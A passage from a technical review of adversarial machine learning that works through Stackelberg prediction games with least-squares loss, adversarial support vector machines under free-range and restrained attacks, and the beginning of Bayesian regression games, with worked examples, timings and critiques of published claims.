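The answer is yes exactly when $f_q$ is non-negative wherever $h$ is zero. Both functions are quadratic and there is only one constraint, so we can use the S-lemma. Since $h$ takes both positive and negative values, the lemma implies that $f_q\ge0$ wherever $h=0$ if and only if there is a number $\lambda$ such that $f_q+\lambda h\ge0$ everywhere. A quadratic function is non-negative everywhere exactly when the symmetric matrix of its coefficients is positive semidefinite, which a computer can check efficiently.

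In the one-point game, $q=0.25$ and $\lambda=1$ give

$$f_{0.25}+h=2\Big(w-\frac{1+\alpha}{2}\Big)^2+\Big(\frac{\alpha-1}{2}\Big)^2 .$$

A sum of squares is never negative, so no weight has a loss below 0.25. Both squares are zero only at $\alpha=1$ and $w=1$, which is the leader's solution, so no weight has a lower loss than this one.

The S-lemma generally fails with several quadratic constraints, and problems with several such constraints can be hard. The satisfiability example in the section on spam filters needed a yes-or-no choice for each variable, which can be written as the quadratic constraint $p_j^2=p_j$. SPG-LS has a single constraint, however many examples and features the data contain.

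*Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (Wei et al.) describes the bilevel form of SPG-LS as NP-hard in general, "even with quadratic losses and simple regularization." Bilevel programs are NP-hard in general, but the description is misleading for SPG-LS, which the paper's introduction calls a tractable subclass. The methods below compute the optimal value of SPG-LS to any chosen accuracy in polynomial time.

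### Thirty semidefinite programs, then one

Bishop and colleagues use bisection to find the lowest loss, which lies between 0 and $\|y\|^2$, the loss of a learner who sets all weights to zero. For the midpoint $q$ of the current interval, they compute the minimum of $f_q$ over the points where $h=0$. If the minimum is negative, some weight vector has a loss below $q$, so the search continues in the lower half; otherwise, it moves to the upper half. Computing each minimum requires solving a semidefinite program, a convex problem in which a matrix that depends linearly on the unknowns must stay positive semidefinite.

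Reaching a tolerance of $\varepsilon$ takes at most $\lceil\log_2(2\|y\|^2/\varepsilon)\rceil$ steps, which is 31 when $\|y\|^2=1000$ and $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$. The proof assumes that every semidefinite program is solved exactly, but real solvers return approximate solutions.

In *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) removed the search. The matrix of $f_q+\lambda h$ is linear in $q$ as well as in $\lambda$, so $q$ can be an unknown too. Calling it $\mu$, they solve

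$$\max_{\mu,\lambda}\ \mu\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad A-\mu B+\lambda C\succeq0,$$

where $A$, $B$ and $C$ are the matrices of $\|Xw+\alpha z-(1+\alpha)y\|^2$, $(1+\alpha)^2$ and $h$, and $\succeq0$ means positive semidefinite. This program is about as large as each of those in the bisection, which needed about 30 per problem in their tests.

They then simplified it further. A change of coordinates makes $B$ and $C$ diagonal, and a rotation also makes $A$ diagonal apart from its last row and column. To find the rotation, they compute a spectral decomposition, which consists of the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of a matrix with $n+1$ rows. The large matrix condition then reduces to simple inequalities,

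$$d_i+\frac{\lambda}{g}\ge0\ \text{ for all }i,\qquad 4\mu\ \le\ c-\lambda-\sum_{i=1}^{n+1}\frac{b_i^2}{d_i+\lambda/g},$$

where $d_i$, $b_i$ and $c$ are entries of the rotated matrix $A$, and a term with $b_i=0$ counts as zero. Wang, Chen and colleagues write these inequalities as a second-order cone program, a type of convex problem that solvers handle much faster than semidefinite programs. The inequalities also show how little of the difficulty is left. For each $\lambda$ the best $\mu$ follows directly, so only one number remains to be found. In the one-point game $\mu=1-\lambda/4-1/(1+\lambda)$, which is largest at $\lambda=1$, where it equals 0.25.

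On synthetic data with 1,000 examples and 2,000 features, bisection took 7,496 seconds, the single semidefinite program 178 seconds and the cone program 0.37 seconds. Wang, Chen and colleagues describe the cone program as more than 20,000 times as fast as bisection. That figure excludes the spectral decomposition, which they list separately. The decomposition took another 0.41 seconds, and including it reduces the speed-up to about 9,700 times. The omission matters more on larger problems. With 3,000 examples and 6,000 features, the decomposition took 10.4 seconds and the cone program 2.6 seconds.

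### Least squares on a sphere

The spectral decomposition was the next obstacle for data with many features. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, avoid it with a change of variables:

$$u=\frac{2w}{\sqrt g\,(1+\alpha)},\qquad v=\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha+1}.$$

Because $\|w\|^2=g\alpha$, the new variables satisfy

$$\|u\|^2+v^2=\frac{4\alpha+(\alpha-1)^2}{(\alpha+1)^2}=1 .$$

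Every weight vector thus corresponds to a point on the unit sphere. This correspondence is a stereographic projection, which cartographers also use to draw a globe on a flat sheet. The weight vector $w=0$ goes to the south pole, $v=-1$, and longer weight vectors go to points closer to the north pole, $v=1$. The formula $w=\sqrt g\,u/(1-v)$ recovers the weight vector from its point on the sphere.

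The fraction disappears as well. Since $\alpha/(1+\alpha)=(1+v)/2$, the predictions after the data generator's reply are linear in $u$ and $v$, and the learner's problem becomes

$$\min_{u,v}\ \Big\|\frac{\sqrt g}{2}Xu+\frac v2z-\Big(y-\frac z2\Big)\Big\|^2\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \|u\|^2+v^2=1 .$$

This is an ordinary least-squares problem except that the solution must lie on the sphere. This constraint makes the problem non-convex because the line segment between two points on the sphere passes through its interior.

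For the one-point game the sphere is a circle, and the objective is $(0.5u-1)^2$. It falls as $u$ rises, so the minimum lies at $u=1$, $v=0$. Converting back gives $w=1$ and a loss of 0.25, as before. The circle also shows why the downhill search from $w=-3$ failed. That weight corresponds to $u=-0.6$, $v=0.8$. Lowering the objective from there means moving along the circle, over the north pole, to $u=1$. On the line of weights, the north pole is infinitely far away, so the search never gets past it.

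To solve larger problems, write $r$ for the vector made up of $u$ and $v$, and $L$ for the matrix $\big(\tfrac{\sqrt g}{2}X,\ \tfrac12z\big)$. The objective is then

$$r^{\top}Hr+2h^{\top}r+p,\qquad H=L^{\top}L,\quad h=L^{\top}(z/2-y),\quad p=\|z/2-y\|^2,$$

where $h$ is now a vector. Wang and colleagues use a Krylov method, which restricts the search to combinations of $h$, $Hh$, $H^2h$ and so on, and adds one more of these vectors at each step. In suitable coordinates the restricted problem is small and cheap to solve. The main expense is multiplying a vector by $L$ and then by its transpose, so the time per step is proportional to $N$, the number of non-zero entries in the data. A version of the method that adds a random perturbation reaches a loss within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum in time roughly proportional to $N/\sqrt\varepsilon$, even in the worst case. In a common, better-behaved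 case the error shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. Wang and colleagues checked the condition for this case on their test data and found that it always held.

The timings for the cone program include the spectral decomposition. On dense data with 5,000 examples and 10,000 features, the cone program took 94.5 seconds and the Krylov solver took 1.6 seconds, a ratio of about 61. The advantage was far greater on sparse data, in which most entries are zero. With 7,500 examples, 15,000 features and one non-zero entry in 10,000, the cone program took 141.5 seconds and the Krylov solver took 0.014 seconds, a ratio of more than 10,000.

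### The alternating direction method

Wei and colleagues solve the sphere problem with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM). They keep two copies of the unknown vector. One copy, $r$, minimizes the least-squares objective without having to lie on the sphere, while the other, $s$, stays on the sphere. A third vector, $e$, accumulates the difference between them and pushes them together. Each round has three updates:

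$$r\leftarrow\Big(H+\frac\rho2I\Big)^{-1}\Big(-h+\frac\rho2(s+e)\Big),\qquad s\leftarrow\frac{r-e}{\|r-e\|},\qquad e\leftarrow e+s-r .$$

The number $\rho>0$ sets how strongly the method penalizes differences between the copies. The matrix in the first update never changes, so the program can compute its Cholesky factorization, a triangular matrix times its transpose, once. Each later round only requires solving two triangular systems.

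| Method | Work done once | Repeated work |
|---|---|---|
| Bisection | None | About 30 semidefinite programs, each with a cost of order $n^3$ per iteration |
| Single semidefinite program | None | Order $n^3$ per iteration |
| Cone program | Spectral decomposition, usually of order $n^3$ | Order $n$ per iteration |
| Krylov method on the sphere | None | Order $N$ per step |
| ADMM with Cholesky, dense data | About $n^3/3$ operations | Order $n^2$ per round |

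Wei and colleagues report the greatest advantage for their ADMM method on sparse data with many features. With 15,000 examples, 30,000 features and one non-zero entry in 10,000, it took 0.68 seconds, compared with 1.35 for the older Krylov solver and 342 for the cone program. But this is close to the best case for ADMM. In their main comparison on sparse data, the Krylov solver was faster in 45 of 60 settings. These included all 40 where at least one entry in 1,000 was non-zero, often by a factor of five or more, and 5 of the 20 sparsest.

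Even ADMM's wins on the sparsest data are uncertain, because the two papers report very different times for the Krylov solver. With 7,500 examples, 15,000 features, and the same sparsity and $g$, the solver took 0.014 seconds on a Xeon workstation in the 2022 paper but 0.64 seconds on a recent Apple laptop in the 2026 paper. ADMM took 0.12 seconds on that laptop. The cone program, by contrast, ran about four times as fast on the laptop as on the workstation. The Krylov code or its settings may have slowed the solver down on the laptop, and if so, fixing the problem could eliminate ADMM's lead.

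### Checking that a solution is global

Wei and colleagues also claim that every limit point of their method is globally optimal. They argue that the sphere problem has no duality gap and that each limit point satisfies the first-order conditions, which for this problem are

$$(H+\nu I)\,r=-h,\qquad \|r\|=1$$

for some number $\nu$, the multiplier of the sphere constraint. The one-point game disproves the claim. There $H$ is diagonal with entries $0.25$ and $0$, and $h=(-0.5,0)$. The best point, $u=1$, satisfies the conditions with $\nu=0.25$. But the point $u=-1$, which corresponds to $w=-1$, satisfies them too, with $\nu=-0.75$. Its loss is 2.25, the highest of any weight. ADMM really can end there. If it starts at $s=(-1,0)$ with $e=0$ and $\rho=5$, it converges to that point.

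What the argument leaves out is a condition on curvature. Wang and colleagues had listed it in 2022 alongside the other two: the matrix $H+\nu I$ must be positive semidefinite. To see why, let $r$ satisfy the first-order conditions and let $r'$ be any other point on the sphere. Write $f$ for the objective. Adding $\nu\|r\|^2$ to it changes every value on the sphere by the same amount, and the resulting quadratic function has zero gradient at $r$. Therefore

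$$f(r')-f(r)=(r'-r)^{\top}(H+\nu I)(r'-r).$$

If $H+\nu I$ is positive semidefinite, the right-hand side is never negative and no point on the sphere is better than $r$. At $u=-1$ in the one-point game, the diagonal entries of this matrix are $-0.5$ and $-0.75$, so the condition fails. Moving to $u=1$ changes the loss by $-0.5\cdot2^2=-2$, from 2.25 to 0.25.

A zero duality gap guarantees only that the global minimum has some multiplier that meets this extra condition. Other first-order points can have multipliers that don't meet it. In their proof, Wei and colleagues set the gradients of the Lagrangian (the objective plus the weighted constraints) to zero and allow a multiplier of either sign. They don't check whether the Lagrangian has a minimum at the resulting point.

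In the one-point game, the bad solution is unlikely to cause trouble in practice, since a slight change in the starting point lets ADMM move away from it. In a second example, again with illustrative numbers, such a change does not help. Take $g=4$ and two data points, one with $x=1$, $y=0.2$ and $z=0$, the other with $x=0$, $y=2$ and $z=4$. On the circle the objective is $(u-0.2)^2+4v^2$, which has its global minimum, 0.64, at $u=1$ and a local minimum, 1.44, at $u=-1$. With $\rho=5$ and $e=0$, ADMM starting near $(-0.9,\,0.44)$ settles at the local minimum, even if the start is changed slightly. The split into two copies also creates a duality gap, since the dual bound is 0, the lowest value of the objective inside the circle, while the lowest value on the circle is 0.64.

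These examples refute the guarantee, but they don't show that ADMM often fails. On the wine, building and insurance data, its losses differed from those of the cone program by less than one part in 10,000. The cone program already includes the missing condition as the inequalities $d_i+\lambda/g\ge0$. Wang and colleagues also tested a Newton method that moves along the sphere, which they say might not reach the global minimum.

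A user can check any computed solution $r$ afterwards. The multiplier is

$$\nu=-r^{\top}(Hr+h),$$

and the vector $(H+\nu I)r+h$ should be zero up to rounding. If $\nu\ge0$, the solution is global, because $H=L^{\top}L$ has no negative eigenvalues. If $\nu$ is negative and there are no more examples than features, the solution is not global, since $H$ then has an eigenvalue of zero. Only when $\nu$ is negative and there are more examples than features does the user need the smallest eigenvalue of $H$, which must be at least $-\nu$. Trying a Cholesky factorization of $H+\nu I$ is an alternative, as it succeeds only if the matrix is positive definite. In the two-point example, the global minimum has $\nu=-0.8$ and the local one $\nu=-1.2$, while the smallest eigenvalue of $H$ is 1. A solution that fails the check can be replaced by one from another starting point or from the cone program.

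### When no best model exists

SPG-LS can also lack an optimal weight vector altogether. Take a single data point with $x=0$ and $y=z=1$. The learner wants to predict 1, the data generator wants the same, and the original feature is useless. After the reply, the loss is

$$\Big(\frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}-1\Big)^2=\frac1{(1+\alpha)^2},\qquad \alpha=\frac{w^2}{g}.$$

The learner's objective approaches zero as $w$ grows but never reaches it. A larger weight lets the data generator bring the prediction closer to 1, so the learner can always improve by increasing the weight. On the circle, the objective is $(v/2-1/2)^2$, which is smallest at the north pole, the only point without a corresponding weight.

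The same thing happens with any number of examples if the data generator wants the true labels, so that $z=y$, and no linear model fits the unaltered data exactly. More generally, the loss approaches $\|z-y\|^2$ as the weight vector gets longer in any direction. If no finite weight vector has a loss that low, then no weight vector minimizes the loss.

Wang and colleagues exclude these cases by assuming that an optimal solution exists. Bishop and colleagues rely on a theorem about fractional programs over a closed and bounded set, but their learner can choose weights of any size. Wang, Chen and colleagues state that one can recover an optimal $w$ from the semidefinite program, without assuming that an optimal solution exists. In the example, the program returns the correct value of 0, but the linear system for recovering $w$ contains the equation $1=0$.

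A solver may return a point just short of the north pole, where the formula $w=\sqrt g\,u/(1-v)$ gives very large weights, so a value of $v$ very close to 1 is a warning sign. Brückner and Scheffer penalized large weights, which ensures that a best model exists. SPG-LS has no such penalty, and adding one would make the objective on the sphere non-quadratic. With a penalty, the learner could still fix the length of $w$, solve a least-squares problem on a sphere of that radius, and repeat this for different lengths.

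### What the model and its tests leave out

The quality of a globally optimal solution depends on the accuracy of the values of $z$ and $g$ used to compute it. The learner must know which prediction each data generator in its training sample would have preferred ($z$) and the penalty for changing the data ($g$). The formula for the reply also uses the same $g$ for every generator. If $g$ varies, each example has its own $\alpha$, so the examples no longer share a denominator and the problem loses its simple form on the sphere.

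In the tests, researchers invented the desired labels using fixed rules. The red wine data describe 1,599 wines by 11 chemical measurements, with a quality score from 0 to 10. A "modest" producer wants every wine to score at least 6, and a "severe" one at least 8. For 52,397 blog posts, the data generator wants the predicted number of comments lowered by 5 or 10. For 372 residential buildings, sellers want a higher predicted price. Nobody observed a real producer or seller changing data in response to a model, so these tests measure how well and how fast each method solves the assumed game.

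Bishop and colleagues report that their solution halved the mean squared error in some experiments. They compared it with Brückner and Scheffer's single-level method and with ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. Ridge regression represents worst-case training because, with a suitable penalty, it is equivalent to least squares against bounded noise. On the wine data, Wang, Chen and colleagues likewise found the lowest errors with the three methods that solve the game globally. In NeurIPS's published reviews of *Optimal Learning from Verified Training Data* (2020), one reviewer thought a baseline, apparently Brückner and Scheffer's, looked "suspiciously bad" and asked whether it was properly tuned. The reply satisfied the reviewer about the experiments, but not about the significance of the results. The meta-review also raised the concern that the setting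 was fairly narrow.

According to Wei and colleagues, Li and Liu (2024) later analysed the sphere method under probabilistic models of the data and showed that the estimation error of its solution is bounded. This result supports the method when the data fit those assumptions, but it doesn't replace the check on $\nu$, which applies to a particular computed solution.

These papers still use spam filtering as a motivating example, but squared losses suit it poorly. Suppose spam has the label $1$ and legitimate mail $-1$. A spam message with a score of $3$ is on the correct side by a wide margin, yet its squared loss is $(3-1)^2=4$, the same as for a spam message with a score of $-1$, which gets through. The learner gives up accuracy near the boundary to reduce the loss on messages it already classifies correctly.

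The data generator's squared loss has a similar fault. A sender with the desired label $z=-1$ wants a score of exactly $-1$, not just one low enough to pass the filter. If the message already scores $-3$ and $\alpha=1$, the best response raises its score to $-2$. The model therefore predicts that the sender will accept a penalty to make a harmless-looking message look more like spam. With the logistic loss, the sender never wants a higher score.

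The features in the linear model can still be any fixed functions of the raw data, as they were in the Potsdam filters, but the model doesn't cover neural networks that learn their own features. One NeurIPS reviewer doubted that the analysis could extend directly beyond linear regression, and Wei and colleagues still list nonlinear predictors and other losses as future work.

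## Adversarial support vector machines

Squared losses make the Stackelberg game easy to solve, but they penalize a filter for classifying spam too confidently. *Adversarial Support Vector Machine Learning* (Zhou, Kantarcioglu and colleagues, 2012) uses a loss designed for classification and still obtains a problem whose global solution standard software can find. The data generator changes the data to hurt the learner as much as possible, within a limit on how far it can move the data.

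The margin of a data point is its label times its score, $y_i(w^{\top}x_i+b)$, where $b$ is a constant the learner adds to every score. The hinge loss is $[1-y_i(w^{\top}x_i+b)]_+$, where $[t]_+=\max(0,t)$, so it is zero once the margin reaches 1. Malicious points have the label $1$ and innocuous ones $-1$. The data generator can add a shift $\delta_i$ to each malicious point but can't change innocuous data, whereas in the Potsdam games honest senders can adapt too.

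### Two limits on the attacker

In the free-range attack, the adversary needs to know only the lowest and highest values, $x_j^{\min}$ and $x_j^{\max}$, that each feature $j$ can take. Its shifts must satisfy

$$C_f\,(x_j^{\min}-x_{ij})\ \le\ \delta_{ij}\ \le\ C_f\,(x_j^{\max}-x_{ij}).$$

The attack fraction $C_f$, which lies between 0 and 1, is the largest fraction of the distance to either end of the range that a point may move. At $C_f=0$ points cannot move, and at $C_f=1$ a malicious point can move anywhere in the range. Zhou and colleagues suggest using the 1st and 99th percentiles as the ends of the range so that a few extreme values don't stretch it.

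The restrained attack reflects what a disguise costs. A thief with a stolen credit card can imitate a normal purchase by spending less, but then earns less. The adversary picks an innocuous target $x_i^t$ for each malicious point, such as the average of the innocuous data, and moves only towards it:

$$0\ \le\ (x_{ij}^t-x_{ij})\,\delta_{ij}\ \le\ C_\xi\Big(1-C_\delta\frac{|x_{ij}^t-x_{ij}|}{|x_{ij}|+|x_{ij}^t|}\Big)(x_{ij}^t-x_{ij})^2 .$$

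The left inequality allows the feature to move only toward its target. Dividing the right inequality by $(x_{ij}^t-x_{ij})^2$ shows that the factor in front of the square is the largest fraction of the distance to the target that the feature may move. The fraction inside the brackets is the relative distance to the target, and $C_\delta$, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly this distance restricts movement. A smaller $C_\delta$ therefore means a more aggressive attack. The discount $C_\xi$, also between 0 and 1, scales the limit on every move by the same factor. It helps when the classes are so close together that even $C_\delta=1$ would let points cross the boundary too easily. Users need to set only one of the two parameters and can leave the other at 1.

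For example, a feature at 0.5 with a target of 0.3 has a relative distance of $0.2/0.8=0.25$. If both parameters are 1, the adversary can move the feature at most 75% of the way to the target, to 0.35.

Because the relative distance depends on where zero lies, it equals 1 whenever a word is absent from a spam message but present in the target, whatever the size of the gap. Setting $C_\delta=1$ therefore forbids adding new innocent words to a message, even though Zhou and colleagues give this as their example of what spammers do.

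### Turning the game into a convex program

For a fixed classifier, the adversary raises the hinge loss as much as possible by making $w^{\top}\delta_i$ as small as possible. In the free-range attack this is a linear problem that separates by feature. The adversary lowers every feature with a positive weight and raises every feature with a negative weight, as far as the limits allow. The largest possible drop in the score is

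$$t_i=C_f\sum_j\Big([w_j]_+(x_{ij}-x_j^{\min})+[-w_j]_+(x_j^{\max}-x_{ij})\Big).$$

A classifier with $w=(2,-1)$ and $b=0$ gives the malicious point $x=(0.5,0.5)$ a score of $2\cdot0.5-0.5=0.5$. If features lie between 0 and 1 and $C_f=0.5$, the adversary can move each feature of this point by up to 0.25 in either direction, so it chooses $\delta=(-0.25,0.25)$. The score falls by $0.5+0.25=0.75$, to $-0.25$, and the point is classified as innocuous. Its hinge loss rises from 0.5 to 1.25.

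In the restrained attack, with the target $(0.3,0.3)$ and both parameters at 1, the first feature moves to 0.35 and the score falls to 0.2, so the classifier still detects this point. The second feature does not change, because moving it towards the target would raise the score.

The learner must choose $w$ with these replies in mind. The product $w^{\top}\delta_i$ is not convex in both variables together, so Zhou and colleagues replace the adversary's linear problem with its dual. The dual uses two non-negative vectors, $u_i$ and $v_i$, whose difference is $w$ for a malicious point. Any such pair gives an upper bound on the drop in the score, and the smallest bound equals the true drop. Since the learner also wants the drop to be small, both minimizations fit into one program:

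$$\min_{w,b,\xi,t,u,v}\ \tfrac12\|w\|^2+C\sum_i\xi_i$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \xi_i\ge0,\qquad \xi_i\ge1-y_i(w^{\top}x_i+b)+t_i,$$

$$t_i\ge C_f\sum_j\Big(v_{ij}(x_j^{\max}-x_{ij})-u_{ij}(x_j^{\min}-x_{ij})\Big),$$

$$u_i-v_i=\tfrac12(1+y_i)\,w,\qquad u_i\ge0,\ v_i\ge0 .$$

Here $\xi_i$ is the worst-case hinge loss, and $C$ sets how much it counts relative to the penalty on large weights. The factor $\tfrac12(1+y_i)$ is 1 for malicious points and 0 for innocuous ones, so innocuous points have no drop. In the example, $u=(2,0)$ and $v=(0,1)$ give $t=0.75$, as before. The objective is a convex quadratic and every constraint is linear, so this program has no poor local minima, unlike Brückner and Scheffer's.

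For the restrained attack, let $e_{ij}$ be the right-hand side of its constraint. The last two lines of the program become

$$t_i\ge\sum_j e_{ij}u_{ij},\qquad (v_{ij}-u_{ij})(x_{ij}^t-x_{ij})=\tfrac12(1+y_i)\,w_j,\qquad u_i\ge0,\ v_i\ge0 .$$

This version has a problem when a malicious point and its target have the same value for a feature. The constraint on $\delta_{ij}$ becomes $0\le0\le0$ and no longer limits the shift, so the equation becomes $0=w_j$ and the learner cannot use that feature at all. Such matches are rare when the target is an average but common when it is a single innocuous message, since two messages usually lack many of the same words. Setting $\delta_{ij}=0$ in these cases solves the problem.

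### Why the order of play doesn't matter here

The program describes a zero-sum Stackelberg game with the learner as leader. The learner commits to $w$ and $b$. The adversary sees them and picks the shifts that maximize the learner's loss. The regularizer doesn't depend on the shifts, so including it in the adversary's payoff doesn't affect which shifts the adversary picks.

However, *A survey of game theoretic approach for adversarial machine learning* (Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi, 2019) lists the same model among the simultaneous games. Both descriptions are right, because this game has a saddle point. The term $[m]_+$ is the largest value of $am$ for $a$ between 0 and 1, so we can let the adversary choose such a number $a_i$ for each point and treat $a_i$ and the product $a_i\delta_i$ as its variables. The learner's cost is linear in these variables and convex in $w$ and $b$, and the allowed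 values form a convex set, so swapping the minimum and the maximum doesn't change the value of the game. The leader's classifier is therefore also the learner's part of a Nash equilibrium, and moving first brings no advantage, unlike in the one-point game with separate costs.

A learner that retrains on the latest attack may never reach an equilibrium. Suppose the adversary can push a weak feature to either side of the innocuous data. If the filter gives the feature a positive weight, the adversary lowers the feature's value, the retrained filter gives it a negative weight, and the adversary raises the value again. Solving the convex program avoids this cycle. For a related linear game, *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022) proves that such alternating replies may not converge, although a pure Nash equilibrium exists and gives these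 unreliable features zero weight.

### Tests on artificial data, email and web pages

Zhou and colleagues compared their classifiers with a standard support vector machine (SVM) and a one-class SVM, which learns a boundary around a single class and rejects points outside it. They simulated attacks by moving each malicious test point a fraction $f$ of the way towards a random innocuous test point. At $f=1$ the two points coincide, so no classifier can tell them apart.

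The email dataset, Spambase, contains 4,601 messages with 57 features, 39.4% of them spam. The web dataset contains 350,000 pages with 254 features. Each training sample had about 230 emails or 3,500 pages, and the accuracies are averages over 10 samples. For the restrained classifiers, the researchers varied $C_\delta$ on the emails and $C_\xi$ on the web pages.

| Classifier | Email, $f=0$ | Email, $f=0.5$ | Email, $f=0.7$ | Web, $f=0$ | Web, $f=0.5$ | Web, $f=0.7$ |
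|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SVM | 0.881 | 0.742 | 0.680 | 0.874 | 0.644 | 0.534 |
| One-class SVM | 0.695 | 0.667 | 0.653 | 0.685 | 0.405 | 0.399 |
| Free-range, $C_f=0.1$ | 0.882 | 0.817 | 0.757 | 0.814 | 0.727 | 0.591 |
| Free-range, $C_f=0.3$ | 0.880 | 0.833 | 0.772 | 0.760 | 0.732 | 0.643 |
| Free-range, $C_f=0.9$ | 0.824 | 0.815 | 0.802 | 0.606 | 0.606 | 0.606 |
| Standard SVM, second run | 0.884 | 0.761 | 0.686 | 0.871 | 0.659 | 0.512 |
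| Restrained, mild ($C_\delta=0.9$ or $C_\xi=0.1$) | 0.874 | 0.766 | 0.720 | 0.873 | 0.699 | 0.552 |
| Restrained, medium (0.5) | 0.874 | 0.849 | 0.804 | 0.855 | 0.772 | 0.641 |
| Restrained, strong ($C_\delta=0.1$ or $C_\xi=0.9$) | 0.836 | 0.839 | 0.815 | 0.822 | 0.749 | 0.671 |

The two runs of the standard SVM differ by up to 0.022, so differences of that size between classifiers mean little. The gains under attack are much larger. On the emails at $f=0.5$, the medium restrained classifier scores 0.849 and the standard SVM scores 0.761.

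Assuming too strong an attack can ruin a classifier. On the web data, the free-range classifier with $C_f=0.9$ scores 0.606 regardless of the real attack because it puts every page in the same class. The worst-case attack at $C_f=1$ explains why, since it could move each malicious point exactly onto an innocuous one, so no feature would help the learner. Assuming too weak an attack also hurts. On artificial data with two well-separated classes, the classifier with $C_f=0.1$ scores 1.000 without an attack but 0.512 under an attack with $f=0.7$, where $C_f=0.5$ still gives 0.930.

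The restrained classifier performed about the same as the standard SVM on a second artificial data set, whose classes were close together. At $f=0.5$ its accuracy was between 0.717 and 0.721 for every value of $C_\xi$, against 0.714 for the standard SVM, while the free-range classifier with $C_f=0.3$ reached 0.807. The relative distance may be why the restrained classifier gained so little. These tests kept $C_\delta$ at 1, which prevents any movement when a feature and its target have opposite signs, and the data lie on both sides of zero. If most malicious points were on the opposite side of zero from their targets, changing $C_\xi$ could have had little effect.

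None of these attacks depends on the classifier. The simulated adversary moves every feature by the same fraction, including features the filter does not use. Zhou and colleagues chose an attack that matches neither of their models to avoid biasing the results, but movement towards innocuous data is closer to the restrained model. The tests therefore measure how well each classifier performs under a fixed kind of change, and an adversary that knew $w$ could do more damage with smaller shifts.

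### Is worst-case training too cautious?

The web results support the Potsdam objection to worst-case training for the free-range model. With $C_f=0.3$, the model loses 0.114 in accuracy when nobody attacks and gains 0.088 at $f=0.5$, so it raises average accuracy only if such an attack is more than about 56% likely. Zhou and colleagues themselves call the free-range assumption "often too pessimistic" in their survey. They add that a player who sticks to an equilibrium strategy against a weak opponent misses the chance to exploit its mistakes.

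Zhou and colleagues respond with the restrained model, which rules out disguises that would destroy the value of the malicious content. On the same web data with $C_\xi=0.5$, the loss without an attack is 0.016 and the gain at $f=0.5$ is 0.113, so the break-even probability of an attack drops to about 12%. This answers the practical complaint well, but Zhou and colleagues overstate the result when they write that the restrained model suffers no loss on the web data without an attack, since it loses 0.049 with $C_\xi=0.9$.

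The deeper objection, about the adversary's motives, still applies to the restrained model, which assumes that the adversary tries to maximize the learner's loss and incurs no penalty for changes within the limit. A real spammer might stop well short of the limit once a message gets through. But these assumptions mean the learner only has to estimate how far a message could plausibly change, not the spammer's profits.

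That limit is a guess, so Zhou and colleagues recommend starting from attack strengths that domain experts consider plausible, then raising the assumed strength until just before accuracy begins to fall. Across their tests, $C_f\le0.3$, $C_\delta\le0.5$ or $C_\xi\ge0.5$ generally worked well. Each parameter can also differ by feature, so a lender could set $C_f$ to zero for facts it has verified.

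### Later variants

Much of the later work replaces the feature-by-feature limits with a ball around each point, which Xu and colleagues had already used in 2009. *Gap Safe Screening Rules for Fast Training of Robust Support Vector Machines* (Nguyen, Tran and Nguyen, 2026) starts from this version and lets points of both classes move up to a distance $\rho_i$. As in the SVM for invariances, each point then needs an extra margin of $\rho_i\|w\|$.

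In the worked example, a ball of radius 0.25 lowers the score by $0.25\sqrt5\approx0.56$, compared with 0.75 for the free-range attack, because the adversary cannot move both features by the full 0.25. The difference grows with the number of features. With 254 equally weighted features, a box that allows each feature to move by $\rho$ lowers the score about 16 times as much as a ball of radius $\rho$. This helps explain why a free-range limit that is harmless on two features can be severely damaging on the web data.

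Nguyen and colleagues also speed up training by computing a region that must contain the best $w$. They use this region to find points whose entire ball certainly lies on one side of the margin. Points on the safe side have zero loss and can be dropped, and the dual variables for points on the other side are already known. According to their abstract, this shortens training considerably and preserves accuracy.

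Other variants change the task. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Design Secure and Resilient Distributed Support Vector Machines* (2018) models an attacker who alters the training data in a network of learners, and *Ensemble Methods for Robust Support Vector Machines using Integer Programming* (2022) looks for shifts that fool the largest number of classifiers in a set. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) applies a robust design to support vector regression. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) uses an SVM that must classify every point correctly under box-shaped shifts to analyse adversarial training.

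Kernels, which allow curved boundaries, are harder to accommodate because the score is no longer linear in the data. *Fast and Scalable Adversarial Training of Kernel SVM via Doubly Stochastic Gradients* (2021) extends the min-max problem from Zhou and colleagues to kernel SVMs, with the attack limited to a ball. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, object that this method and an earlier one bound the attack in feature space, which is often "over-conservative". They work with the original inputs instead and add $\varepsilon\|\nabla f(x_i)\|_1$ to the logistic loss of each point, where $f$ is the score and $\varepsilon$ is the largest change to any input. For a linear score, the gradient is $w$, and the added term is exactly the largest drop that a box-shaped attack can cause. For a curved score, the term approximates that drop when the changes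 are small.

This training made the kernel classifier harder to fool on images of clothing, but also gave it the lowest accuracy of the 13 models compared on unaltered images.

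## Games with an adversary of unknown type

Most of the games so far require the learner to know the data generator's cost function, but a learner can rarely specify it. Guo, Jordan and Lin (2021), in *A Variational Inequality Approach to Bayesian Regression Games*, give the example of an internet security company that cannot know exactly how much its attackers earn. In the Potsdam trials, Brückner and colleagues could not estimate the senders' costs from newer mail either. Senders also differ, so even a good estimate of the average sender's costs might describe few of them.

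The Potsdam group was aware of the problem. In *Transfer Learning Adversarial Learning*, a set of lecture slides on the Nash filters, Scheffer calls the equilibrium solution "probably not quite realistic for most applications", though perhaps more realistic than ignoring the adversary or assuming the worst. He also defines the alternative, a game of incomplete information, in which at least one player is uncertain about another's costs.

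### A prior over types

Game theorists describe uncertainty about the adversary with types, each of which is one possible set of costs or abilities. In the resulting Bayesian game, the learner assigns probabilities to the types before the game begins, and then minimizes its expected cost under this distribution, called the prior.

Großhans, Sawade and colleagues (2013), in *Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems*, applied this idea to regression, where the learner predicts numbers. With squared losses, the two players' costs are

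$$\hat\theta_{-1}(w,\dot x)=\sum_{i=1}^n c_{-1,i}\,(w^{\top}\dot x_i-y_i)^2+\|w\|^2,$$

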